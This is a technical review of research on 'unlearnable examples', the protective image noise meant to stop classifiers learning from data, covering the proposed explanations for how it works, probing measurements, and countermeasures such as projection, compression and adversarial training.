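Liu and colleagues give the best reply in defence of linear shortcuts. They show that a linear cue can do great harm to a deep network, using noise made with only a linear surrogate. They propose that protected data make deep networks behave more like linear models, so the networks lose the ability to learn complex features.

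They tested this indirectly with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes a single straight step, so it should work best on networks that are close to linear. They trained one network on a dataset in which 90% of the images were protected, and another on only the clean 10%. A shift of 1/255 reduced the first network's accuracy from 74.81% to 19.60% and the second's from 68.78% to 48.56%. When half the images were protected, all eight kinds of noise they tried made networks more vulnerable to the attack.

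But vulnerability to this attack is a poor measure of linearity, because a network that has learned to detect faint patterns will react strongly to small changes in pixels whether or not it is linear. A more direct test would be to average two images and check whether the network's scores for the result equal the average of its scores for the originals, as they would in a linear model.

Linearization could explain why a deep network loses its usual advantage over a linear model, but not why it does worse than one. A ResNet-18 that behaved exactly like a linear classifier trained on the same error-minimizing noise would score about 32%, but the actual network scores 24%. Interference from the noise detectors, or small changes growing as they pass through the layers, might explain the difference.

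### Losing content that a network already knows

All three theories are about what a network learns first or most, so they don't explain as well what happens to a network that has already learned the content. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and continued its training on images with the one-pixel shortcut. It still ended up classifying clean images badly.

Starvation alone doesn't predict this. A network trained on clean images already classifies nearly all the one-pixel images correctly, so the loss starts small and there is little pressure to learn the pixel. In the two-cue example, too, the content weight stops growing but never shrinks.

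One possible cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Gradients from the loss normally counteract this in useful weights. Without those gradients, a final-layer weight would halve about every three and a half epochs at the initial learning rate, under the settings Wu and colleagues list for their experiments. The model could then lose what it has learned about image content while the noise keeps the training loss low. Continuing training without weight decay would test this.

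## Measurements inside trained networks, and what it means to have learned a feature

A network may fail on clean images because its inner layers compute no useful information about their content, or because they compute it but the last layer gives it too little weight. Researchers can't use the network's final answers to distinguish these cases, so they measure its activations, which are the numbers its layers produce for each image. Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor $g$, which turns an image into a list of numbers (512 in a ResNet-18), and a last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest sum.

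### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) developed a simple test of whether networks that rely on natural shortcuts have also learned the content of the images. They froze the feature extractor and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. The new layer can only reweight existing features, so if it classifies well, those features must already have contained the content.

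One example uses pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the background matched the type of bird in every training picture, a ResNet-50 classified only 38.4% of test pictures correctly for its worst combination of bird and background. On a plain grey background, the same network got about 94% right for its worse type of bird, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognize the birds, though it was helped by initial weights from training on ImageNet.

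Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst mismatched combination of digit and image. With a retrained last layer, the networks could still identify the lower image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but they did much worse if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Protected data are closer to this hardest case, because protective noise also matches every label and is usually much simpler than the content. This suggests that retraining the last layer should work badly on protected data.

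Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the test on protected data in 2023. They trained a ResNet-18 on each kind of noise for 60 epochs and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. For each checkpoint, they froze the feature extractor, computed the features of 5,000 clean training images, and fitted a new linear classifier to them. They measured the classifier's accuracy on clean test images and reported the best result from any checkpoint. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained network with random weights.

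The table gives these best scores on CIFAR-10 in percent, with results for three other networks.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Error-maximizing noise | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
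| NTGA noise | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
| Four patches, class-wise | 48.09 | 43.29 | 48.65 | 52.60 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70 | 39.63 | 52.02 | 56.04 |
| Hypercube patches | 43.31 | 40.86 | 58.22 | 50.95 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 41.02 | 39.13 | 40.59 | 49.10 |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

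The ResNet-18 trained on error-maximizing noise classified 7.96% of clean test images correctly with its original last layer, but its features could support almost 70% with a retrained one. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks learn nothing but the noise. However, the claim is nearly true for a ResNet-18 trained on class-wise error-minimizing noise, since none of the 60 checkpoints had better features than the untrained network.

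An untrained network is a weak baseline. Someone with 5,000 clean images could instead train a whole network on them. Yu and colleagues did this and got 82.6%, which is higher than any score in the table. The experiment is a good test of what the features contain, but not a useful way to exploit protected data.

Small gains over the untrained network are also uncertain. Each score is the best of 60, picked by test accuracy, while the baseline comes from a single random network. The baseline is 35.97% in the results table but 40% in the figure captions, and at 40% the gain for sample-wise error-minimizing noise disappears.

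Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that every protected network had a lower test loss after retraining than the untrained one, and take this as further evidence of useful features. But the untrained network's loss was 2.379, worse than the 2.303 from giving all ten classes equal probability. A classifier with 36% accuracy can only have a loss that high if it is very confident in many wrong answers. Some of the improvement in loss may therefore come from less overconfidence rather than better features.

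### Checkpoints, layers and networks

The best checkpoint came at different points in training for different kinds of noise. The features improved throughout training with error-maximizing and NTGA noise, and for error-maximizing noise the final checkpoint still supported nearly 70% accuracy. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, the features were best in the first epochs and then got worse.

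This helps to explain the accuracy curves for random noise, where clean accuracy rises to about two thirds and then falls to chance. The features themselves deteriorated, so the network lost much of the content, at least from the layer that feeds the classifier. If the last layer had only stopped using the content, retraining it would have recovered the content from the later checkpoints.

Earlier layers may hold features that the last layer lacks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, and that fitting the new classifier to features from all layers improved results on several benchmarks with natural shortcuts. The scores for protected data are therefore closer to a lower limit on what the whole network contains.

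The vision transformer learned useful features from every kind of noise in the table, gaining at least 7.5 points over its untrained version. With class-wise error-minimizing noise, retraining its last layer raised its accuracy from 12.19% to 44.90%. The same noise made a GoogLeNet's features 11.76 points worse than untrained ones. A GoogLeNet has 1,024 features to a ResNet-18's 512, which may explain its high untrained score but not why training lowered it. Whether noise keeps a network from learning the content evidently depends on the network as well as the noise.

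The effect of the noise also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, an untrained ResNet-18 scored 32.05% after retraining. Error-maximizing noise raised this to 87.06%, but the two kinds of error-minimizing noise lowered it to 26.76% and 22.48%, and class-wise random noise lowered it to 27.35%. On CIFAR-100, random noise gave the best features, scoring 47.41%, against 8.13% for the untrained network.

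A high score doesn't show where the features came from. Error-maximizing noise contains features of real classes, so a network could learn these from the noise rather than the pictures underneath. Autoregressive and random noise contain nothing taken from photographs, so the gain must come from the pictures. Even then, the network may have learned only general features such as edges and textures, which it could have learned from any photographs.

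### Information shared by clean and protected features

Zhu and colleagues proposed a different measurement in March 2026. They took the features of each clean image, $Z=g(X)$, and those of its protected version, $Z'=g(X')$, and estimated the mutual information between them. For values sorted into bins, this is

$$I(Z;Z')=\sum_{z,z'}p(z,z')\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')} .$$

This measure is zero if the clean features don't help predict the protected ones, and it rises the more they help. Zhu and colleagues argue that noise works by reducing it.

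Mutual information is very hard to estimate for hundreds of features at once, so they projected each set of features onto a random direction, which leaves one number per image. They then sorted the numbers into 100 bins and computed the mutual information from the counts. They did this separately within each class, averaging over 2,000 projections and then over the classes. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

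The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, next to the retraining scores where both exist.

| Noise | Mutual information | Clean test accuracy (%) | Best retraining score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 94.45 | – |
| Random, no relation to the label | 0.675 | 94.11 | – |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 0.640 | 24.17 | 39.56 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 0.629 | 22.94 | 41.02 |
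| NTGA | 0.613 | 23.11 | 57.12 |
| Transferable | 0.609 | 11.25 | – |
| Game-theoretic | 0.590 | 12.04 | – |
| Error-maximizing | 0.587 | 11.21 | 69.99 |
| Stable error-minimizing | 0.575 | 14.78 | – |
| Autoregressive | 0.562 | 17.41 | 58.73 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own | 0.497 | 9.95 | – |

The rank correlation between the loss of information and the loss of accuracy is 0.78, much higher than the 0.03 and 0.28 for linear separability. But this figure includes random noise, which does no harm, and the paper's own noise, which was designed to lower the measure. These two lie at opposite ends of both rankings and pull the correlation up. Without the random noise, which the separability comparison left out, the correlation is 0.70. For the eight kinds of noise that other researchers designed, it is 0.57, and eight are too few to rule out chance.

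An experiment that changes the mutual information directly is more convincing. Zhu and colleagues regenerated error-minimizing noise with an added penalty on mutual information. Measured mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and clean test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. The penalty may have changed the noise in other ways, but we would expect this result if lower mutual information reduces accuracy.

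The paper's own data also show that a drop of about 0.07 in the measure is not enough to cause the damage. When the network was trained on adversarial examples, error-minimizing noise lowered the measure by 0.073, almost exactly as much as in ordinary training (0.072). But accuracy fell by only half a point, compared with 70 points in ordinary training.

#### The covariance bound

To make noise that lowers the information, Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on it. They assume that within each class $Y$, the protected features are close to a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_Y$, and they measure closeness by a divergence of at most $\epsilon<1$. Their proof then gives

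$$I(Z;Z')\le\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y-H(Z'\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_Y\,C_Y\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the protected features once the clean ones are known, and $C_Y$ depends on how high and low the density gets. (The theorem as printed has a plus sign before $H(Z'\mid Z)$, but the proof arrives at a minus.) The determinant of $\Sigma_Y$ is small when the features of a class lie close together. This is why their own noise makes the protected images of a class look alike to the network.

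The argument also assumes that $H(Z'\mid Z)$ stays constant while the covariance shrinks, which can fail badly. If every feature is halved, the covariance term falls by $d\log 2$, but $H(Z'\mid Z)$ falls by the same amount. The two changes cancel because mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the features. Bringing features together lowers it only if the differences between images shrink relative to the remaining uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues noticed a related problem in practice, since normalization layers rescale features, and relied mainly on the angles between features instead of the distances.

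### Why the two measures disagree

Mutual information and retraining scores rank the five kinds of noise in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Error-minimizing noise preserves the most information by both measurements of information, but its features give the lowest retraining scores. The highest scores come from the features of error-maximizing noise, which preserves less information.

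They turn out to measure different parts of the same quantity. A trained network classifies almost all protected training images correctly, so the protected features $Z'$ practically determine the label $Y$. When they do, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Z;Z')=I(Z;Z'\mid Y)+I(Z;Y).$$

The term $I(Z;Z'\mid Y)$ is the information that clean and protected features share among images of the same class, and $I(Z;Y)$ is the information that clean features contain about the class. Zhu and colleagues estimate only the within-class term, which they equate with the total in their derivation. Last-layer retraining tests the information about the class, which they leave out.

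The within-class part can miss even a very simple shortcut. Suppose the feature extractor is linear and the noise is class-wise, so that

$$g(x+\delta_y)=g(x)+g(\delta_y).$$

The noise then shifts the features of every image in a class by the same amount. Within the class, the clean features still predict the protected ones perfectly, however large the shift. The last layer could classify the images by this shift alone, and the measure would not fall.

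The reverse can happen with error-maximizing noise, which replaces features of the right class with features of another. The features of the protected images may then have little to do with those of the clean images. But the network still has detectors for these features, and the detectors also respond to clean images, so a new last layer only has to attach the right labels.

The two teams also trained their networks differently. Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.5 and apparently measured the finished networks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and picked the best checkpoint. This could explain much of the disagreement for autoregressive noise, whose best features appear early. It can't explain the result for error-maximizing noise, where the final features were nearly as good as the best ones.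 It can't explain the result for error-minimizing noise either, because no checkpoint scored above 39.56%. Measuring both quantities on the same checkpoints would show how much the training matters.

### Do protected data make networks more linear?

The linearization hypothesis of Liu and colleagues also concerns the inside of these networks. The main evidence for it is that networks trained partly on protected images lose extra accuracy under the fast gradient sign method.

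The link to linearity comes from how the attack works. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the right class over its nearest rival, and $\epsilon$ the size of the shift in each pixel value. The attack uses the slope at the original image, so to a first approximation it changes the lead by

$$-\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

This estimate stays accurate over the whole step, and the attack works as planned, if the network is nearly linear, but the slope at the start does not predict well what happens further along when the network curves sharply.

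But the formula also depends on the size of the slopes, so two exactly linear models can differ in how fragile they are. Suppose both give the right class a lead of 2. If the absolute slopes add up to 255 in one model, a shift of 1/255 lowers its lead to 1 and the answer stays right. If they add up to 1,020 in the other, the same shift lowers its lead to −2 and the answer becomes wrong. The large slopes needed to detect very faint noise are therefore enough to make a network fragile.

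A linear classifier can classify at most about 55% of autoregressive noise correctly, so a network that classifies it almost perfectly must be using nonlinear steps. When half of the training images were protected, this noise added 25.15 points to the drop in accuracy from a shift of 1/255. The largest effect among the eight kinds of noise was only slightly higher, at 25.44 points for error-maximizing noise. Error-minimizing noise, which a linear classifier sorts perfectly, added only 13.37 points. If the attack measured linearity, autoregressive noise should have had one of the smallest effects.

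The networks in this comparison also classified about 90% of clean test images correctly before the attack, while linear classifiers get around 40%. So although half of their training data was protected, the networks were still far from linear. The hypothesis is about networks trained entirely on protected images, but their clean accuracy is already so low that an attack can hardly lower it further.

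At lower proportions the effect is inconsistent. With 20% of the images protected by hypercube patches, the network lost 28.12 points under the attack, less than the 31.19 points lost by a network trained on the clean images alone. With 30% protected by error-maximizing noise, the losses were nearly equal, at 28.03 and 28.10 points.

Liu and colleagues took two further measurements on networks trained entirely on protected images. For noise made with their own method, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all ten class scores with respect to every pixel value. Its singular values, which measure how strongly the scores react to pixel changes in different directions, were larger than after clean training. On average, the largest grew by about 5%, to 72.76, and the smallest more than doubled, to 0.799. This confirms that the network became more sensitive to pixel changes. It doesn't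 show whether the network became more linear, because a linear network has the same Jacobian for every image, and averages over 10,000 images can't show whether the matrices became more alike.

They also compared the weight gradients from different clean images of the same class. The average cosine similarity was 0.10 to 0.20 after clean training and 0.27 to 0.73 after training on protected images, which they interpret as a loss of diverse features. Another possible reason is that networks trained on protected images misclassify most clean images and put many of them into the same few classes. These similar mistakes could make the gradients more alike even if the features were still diverse.

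The measurements show that networks trained on protected data are more sensitive to small changes, but provide only weak evidence that these networks are more linear.

### Four senses of having learned a feature

Researchers disagree about whether networks learn the content of protected images partly because they use "learn" in at least four ways. It can mean that a feature is decodable from the network's activations, that it is more decodable than it was before training, that the network's output depends on it, or that it lets someone train a new classifier with only a few labels.

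#### Decodable

A feature is decodable if a separate classifier, called a probe, can read it from the activations. This is the weakest sense of having learned a feature, because a powerful enough probe could recover a great deal from the raw pixels alone. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe (such as the retrained last layer) can read it, and how complex a probe has to be to extract it.

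By this standard, every network in the retraining experiment would count as having learned something about CIFAR-10's classes, including those with random weights. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. A linear probe on an untrained network could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random filters scramble an image but preserve much of its information, so decoding a feature from a network does not show that the network learned it.

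#### More decodable than before training

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one fixes this problem. Hermann and Lampinen found that training a network on one feature, such as shape, made that feature easier to decode than before training. Features unrelated to the label became harder to decode, though decoding accuracy for them stayed above chance.

Their results for two features that both predict the label perfectly are the most relevant to protected data. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and the neglected feature was sometimes *less* decodable after training than before. Class-wise error-minimizing noise seems to have the same effect on the content of the images. The drop with a ResNet-18 is under 2 points, which could be chance, but the drops of nearly 12 points with a GoogLeNet and nearly 10 points on SVHN are harder to dismiss.

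In this sense, a ResNet-18 learns content from images with error-maximizing, NTGA, autoregressive or class-wise random noise, although it later loses much of it with the last two types. It learns little or no content from images with error-minimizing noise. A vision transformer learns some content with all five types of noise.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that the favoured feature was the one a probe could decode better before training. This suggests a way to measure how easy protective noise is to learn without measuring the damage it does. One could test how well a probe on an untrained network decodes the label from the noise in protected images, then check whether this predicts which kinds of noise the network learns before the content.

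#### Used

Information can be easy to decode from a network and still have no effect on its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

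*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. It reports that probes could read the count from the last layer's activations for the objects, but that replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

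To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. The transplant tests do this for the noise, and in most of the networks the output followed the noise, in more than 99% of cases for autoregressive noise. For the content, the clearest case is error-maximizing noise, because accuracy below chance means that the answers depend on what the clean images show. That network uses the content in the ordinary sense but attaches the wrong labels to it.

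For other kinds of noise, a removal test would be more informative. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which Elazar and colleagues erased the information a probe had found in a language model and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on that information. In a network trained on protected images, one could erase the directions that the retrained last layer uses and check whether the network's answers on clean images change when it uses its original last layer. If they don't, the network encoded the content of the images but did not use it to produce those answers.

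#### Reusable with few labels

A probe needs fewer labeled examples to reach a given accuracy when the network has learned good features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a method by Voita and Titov (2020) that scores a probe by both its final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it, such as the number of training examples. Probes on two networks might both reach 70% accuracy with 5,000 labels, but one of them might need only 200.

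The retraining experiment is weak evidence on this question because it used 5,000 labels for CIFAR-10, or 500 per class, which is enough to train a whole network from scratch to a similar or higher accuracy. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, 5,000 labels is only about 50 per class. There, the best features from protected data (with class-wise random noise) gave 23.30% accuracy, compared with 3.64% for an untrained network's features, which are again a weak baseline. The experiment lacks a curve of accuracy against the number of labels, both for protected features and for networks trained only on the labelled images. Tests on new classes or other tasks would show whether the features are useful more broadly.

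### What low test accuracy says about protection

Papers still evaluate protection mostly by clean test accuracy, which *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* calls "an empirical measurement of unlearnability". This is the right measure for an owner who only wants to spoil the resulting classifier, because a network that gets 12% of ordinary images right is unusable as it stands.

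An owner who wants the images to teach a network nothing needs more evidence than low test accuracy. Liu and colleagues define unlearnability as preventing a network from extracting useful features, but they prefer chance-level accuracy as the standard, which measures the network's answers rather than its features. The ResNet-18 trained on autoregressive noise came close to that standard, at 13.77%, but earlier in training its features were good enough to support 58.73% accuracy. A trainer who saved the network at that earlier point would have the better features.

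The difference matters most when the last layer isn't needed after training. Face-recognition systems, for example, often discard it and compare the features of two photographs directly. Low accuracy through the original last layer would therefore give little assurance that the people in those photographs can't be recognized.

A high score after retraining a network's last layer doesn't prove a breach of privacy. It shows that the network can tell cats from ships with help from 5,000 clean images, but not that it has kept anything specific to a protected photograph. One could test for this by training a second network on protected images of unrelated things and retraining its last layer in the same way. If the second network scored as well, the protected images of cats and ships had contributed only general visual features to the first.

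Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend last-layer retraining as a routine test for new kinds of noise. The test would need to specify which network to use, because class-wise error-minimizing noise passes with a ResNet-18 and fails with a vision transformer.

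## What changes when the noise is removed or the training set-up differs

If a network fails on clean images because it relies on the noise, removing the noise from its training images should let it learn their content. Researchers developed ways to do this so that people could train on unlearnable examples anyway, but the same experiments test whether the noise causes the failure. Removing the noise usually damages the content a little too, so the network should be compared with one trained on clean images given the same treatment. If accuracy returns to that level, the noise was the cause and the content was still usable. If accuracy stays low, the result is ambiguous, because the treatment may not have removed the noise the network relies on.

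### Deleting ten directions

A linear classifier trained on protected images often learns the noise, and its weights then show where the noise is. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this in a method called orthogonal projection.

1. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the protected images for 20 epochs. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix $W$ with ten columns of 3,072 numbers, one column per class.
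2. The trainer factors the matrix as $W=QR$. The columns of $Q$ have length 1, are perpendicular to each other, and cover the same directions as the columns of $W$.
3. The trainer replaces each image $x$ with $x-QQ^\top x$ and trains a ResNet-18 on the results.

The product $Q^\top x$ measures how much of each direction the image contains, and the subtraction removes that amount. The images lose only ten of their 3,072 dimensions.

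With class-wise noise, the shortcut explanation makes an exact prediction. Suppose the classifier has recovered the noise patterns, so that each pattern $p_y$ is a combination of the columns of $Q$. Then $QQ^\top p_y=p_y$, and

$$(I-QQ^\top)(x+p_y)=(I-QQ^\top)x .$$

Deleting ten directions from the images removes the noise and leaves the rest of the clean image. The network should therefore do about as well as one trained on clean images after the same treatment, which scored 90.16%. Accuracy rose from 14.49% to 89.98% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, and from 10.03% to 90.37% with class-wise random noise. The comparison is not quite a strict test, since the ten directions deleted from the clean images were different. For the one-pixel shortcut, the linear weights identified the altered pixels, and accuracy rose from 15.35% to 87.94%.

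For autoregressive noise, the projection changed test accuracy from 13.77% to 13.03%. This failure shows that deleting ten directions doesn't by itself make a network learn the content of the images. The linear classifier can't find autoregressive noise, so it presumably learned some of the content instead, and the projection deleted that.

A linear classifier can sort sample-wise error-minimizing noise perfectly once the clean images are subtracted, but projection raised accuracy only to 65.17%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to projection fitting its classifier to the noisy images, which are more complex than the noise alone. Another possible reason is that a classifier can sort the noise without capturing all of it. Suppose the noise is (3, 1) in one class and (−3, −1) in the other. A classifier with the weights (1, 0) makes no mistakes, but deleting its direction leaves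 1 and −1 in the second position, and these still predict the class. Sample-wise noise can spread over far more than ten directions, so projection leaves more of it behind.

The table shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for projection and three other countermeasures. The first three columns of results come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues, who trained their networks somewhat differently.

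| Training images | No counter-measure | Projection | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 90.16 | 87.16 | 88.84 | 87.67 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | 85.56 | – | – |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 | 85.64 | 89.15 | 70.94 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.86 | 25.83 | 87.07 | 69.35 | 83.56 |
| Error-maximizing | 7.96 | 14.74 | 85.32 | 19.38 | 84.01 |
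| NTGA | 40.78 | 82.21 | 84.85 | 70.55 | 67.31 |
| Hypercube patches | 25.75 | 87.99 | 86.18 | 82.79 | 40.20 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.09 | 38.38 | 87.64 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 87.94 | 11.77 | – | – |

For every kind of noise in the table, at least one countermeasure raises accuracy to 84% or more, so the content of the images could still be learned in every case. No single countermeasure works on every kind, and the differences hint at where each cue lies.

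### Colour and fine detail

Converting an image to greyscale replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one weighted average, usually $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. Noise that raises one colour while lowering another can cancel out in that average. For example, adding 8 to red and subtracting 4 from green changes the grey value by only about 0.04.

The cue in error-minimizing noise must lie almost entirely in differences between the colour channels, since grey images that contain the noise train a network as well as clean grey images do. Shuffling the three channels during training keeps those differences but changes which channels they fall on, and it raised accuracy only to 57.64%.

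Greyscale had a smaller effect on autoregressive noise, which uses a different rule for each colour channel. The grey noise is a sum of three series, and none of the three matching filters alone returns zero on that sum. Applying all three in sequence does give zero, except near the borders, because each filter removes the series it matches. A network with several layers could learn to do this, which may be why accuracy rose only to 38.38%.

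JPEG compression can test whether the shortcut depends on fine detail. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely for finer patterns. Lower quality settings round all the patterns more coarsely. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) had already shown that compression is an effective countermeasure, and Liu and colleagues measured its effect at nine quality settings.

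Autoregressive noise was among the most fragile under compression. Accuracy was already 53.53% at a compression quality of 90, and at 30 it reached 87.64%, almost the same as the 87.67% for clean images compressed the same way. Rounding changes neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts, which disrupts the relation between them that the network relies on. This shows that autoregressive noise, too, blocks learning only while its cue is intact, which the projection results had not shown.

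The hypercube patches resisted JPEG compression much better, with accuracy at 40.20% for a quality of 30 and recovering to 79.34% only at a quality of 10. Each patch shifts the average colour of an area, and JPEG preserves averages better than it preserves other features of an image. The two hand-built kinds of noise thus respond in opposite ways, since projection removes the fixed, coarse patches while compression removes the variable, fine autoregressive noise.

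Compression also works against error-maximizing noise, raising accuracy from 20.10% at a quality of 90 to 84.01% at a quality of 30. This confirms that the noise lowers accuracy but doesn't show how, because the rounding in compression would remove fine patterns whether they were meaningless or carried features of the wrong class.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training leaves the protected images as they are and changes how the network learns from them. At each step, an attack looks for a small extra change $\eta$ that raises the loss as much as possible, and the network trains on the result:

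$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta),\,y_i\big).$$

In adversarial training, if the budget $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the protective noise, the attack can set $\eta=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. A network that relied only on the noise would then fail, so the network has to use the image content to keep its loss low.

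Using adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 84% to 87% accuracy for almost every kind of noise, compared with 87.16% for clean images. Accuracy with the one-pixel shortcut stayed at 11.77%, and Wu and colleagues found almost the same, 11.08%. The attack can darken a white pixel only from 255 to 247, which is too little to hide the pixel. The result depends on whether the attack can cancel the cue, not on how simple the cue is, since the one-pixel change is far simpler than most of the noise that adversarial training defeats.

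The budget can't be the whole explanation, though. When Liu and colleagues tried a budget of only 2/255, which is too small to cancel noise of 8/255, accuracy with error-minimizing noise still reached 87.04%, compared with 88.31% for clean images. This may be because the attack is matched to the network more precisely than the noise is. Suppose the network detects the noise with a weighted sum of the pixels, using the weights $w$. The protective noise can change this sum by at most $\tfrac{8}{255}\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the total of the absolute weights, and it reaches that maximum only if the change to every pixel has the right sign. The attack is computed from the weights, so it always changes the sum by its full $\tfrac{2}{255}\|w\|_1$. It can therefore cancel any noise whose effect is less than a quarter of the noise's maximum.

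Robust error-minimizing noise, which the owner computes to withstand such attacks, resists them better, as expected. Accuracy was 29.01% at a budget of 2/255 and 42.84% at 4/255, but recovered to 82.67% at 8/255.

Wu and colleagues explain the different weaknesses by how much of the image each cue covers. Adversarial training changes the whole image slightly, so it disrupts noise that covers the whole image, whereas Cutout can remove a single pixel. This suggested combining the two kinds of noise. When every image had both error-minimizing noise and an altered pixel, accuracy under adversarial training was 10.61%, compared with 83.02% for the error-minimizing noise alone. Accuracy with Cutout was 24.38%, compared with 61.68% for the altered pixel alone. Accuracy with orthogonal projection was 39.43%, also much lower than for the pixel alone.

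According to the shortcut explanation, a network needs only one working cue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* by adding both fine pixel noise, which survives countermeasures aimed at coarse patterns, and a uniform colour shift for each class, which survives countermeasures aimed at fine patterns. They report that under seven countermeasures, models trained on their images had lower average accuracy than models trained on images from 12 earlier methods.

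### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining tests whether networks learn the noise because it is easier to learn than the content of the images. A pretrained network already has features for recognizing objects, so the content is easier for it to use, while the noise still predicts every label as well as before. If the explanation is right, pretraining should make the network rely less on the noise.

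Li, Xu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained all its layers on protected CIFAR-10 images at a low learning rate of 0.001, then measured its accuracy on clean test images. The results in percent were as follows.

| Training images | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42 | 61.82 |
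| Hypercube patches | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Transferable noise | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25 | 23.17 |

Accuracy rose for every kind of noise, but by very different amounts. Transferable noise became almost useless, while game-theoretic noise still protected the images fairly well. Game-theoretic noise was less effective on a pretrained ResNet-50, which reached 71.42% accuracy. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy on the training images and on clean test images rose together, as would be expected if the network were learning the images' content.

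The pretrained network also learned from protected images when the training data included clean ones. It scored 67.57% after training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10. Adding the other nine tenths with error-minimizing noise raised its accuracy to 77.28%, about 60% of the gain from adding them without noise. With transferable noise, the network got more than 90% of that gain. Protected images add very little for networks trained from scratch.

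Li, Xu and colleagues then replaced the pretrained layers step by step with layers of random weights, until no pretrained layers remained. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more layers. If the training procedure stayed the same throughout, this shows that the pretrained features help the network learn content, and that the low learning rate can't explain the whole improvement.

In tests that froze one block of the pretrained network at a time, freezing the first or second block raised accuracy for several kinds of noise, and freezing the third or fourth lowered it. This agrees with the finding that noise usually has to change the layers nearest the image.

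#### Do the early layers filter out the noise?

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* proposes that frozen early layers filter out protective noise. These layers learned to respond to the smooth, large-scale variation that dominates photographs, while most protective noise is strongest at medium and fine scales. In the pretrained network, features of clean and protected images stayed very similar, with cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. In a network trained from scratch on protected images, the similarity fell with depth.

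Noise of 8/255 is so faint that a clean image and its protected version already have a similarity above 0.99 before the first layer, so the high similarity after the frozen layers doesn't show that they remove the noise. A better description is that training from scratch on protected images makes the early layers amplify the noise, and freezing them prevents this. That is enough for the argument, because the later layers then receive a strong signal from the content and only a weak one from the noise.

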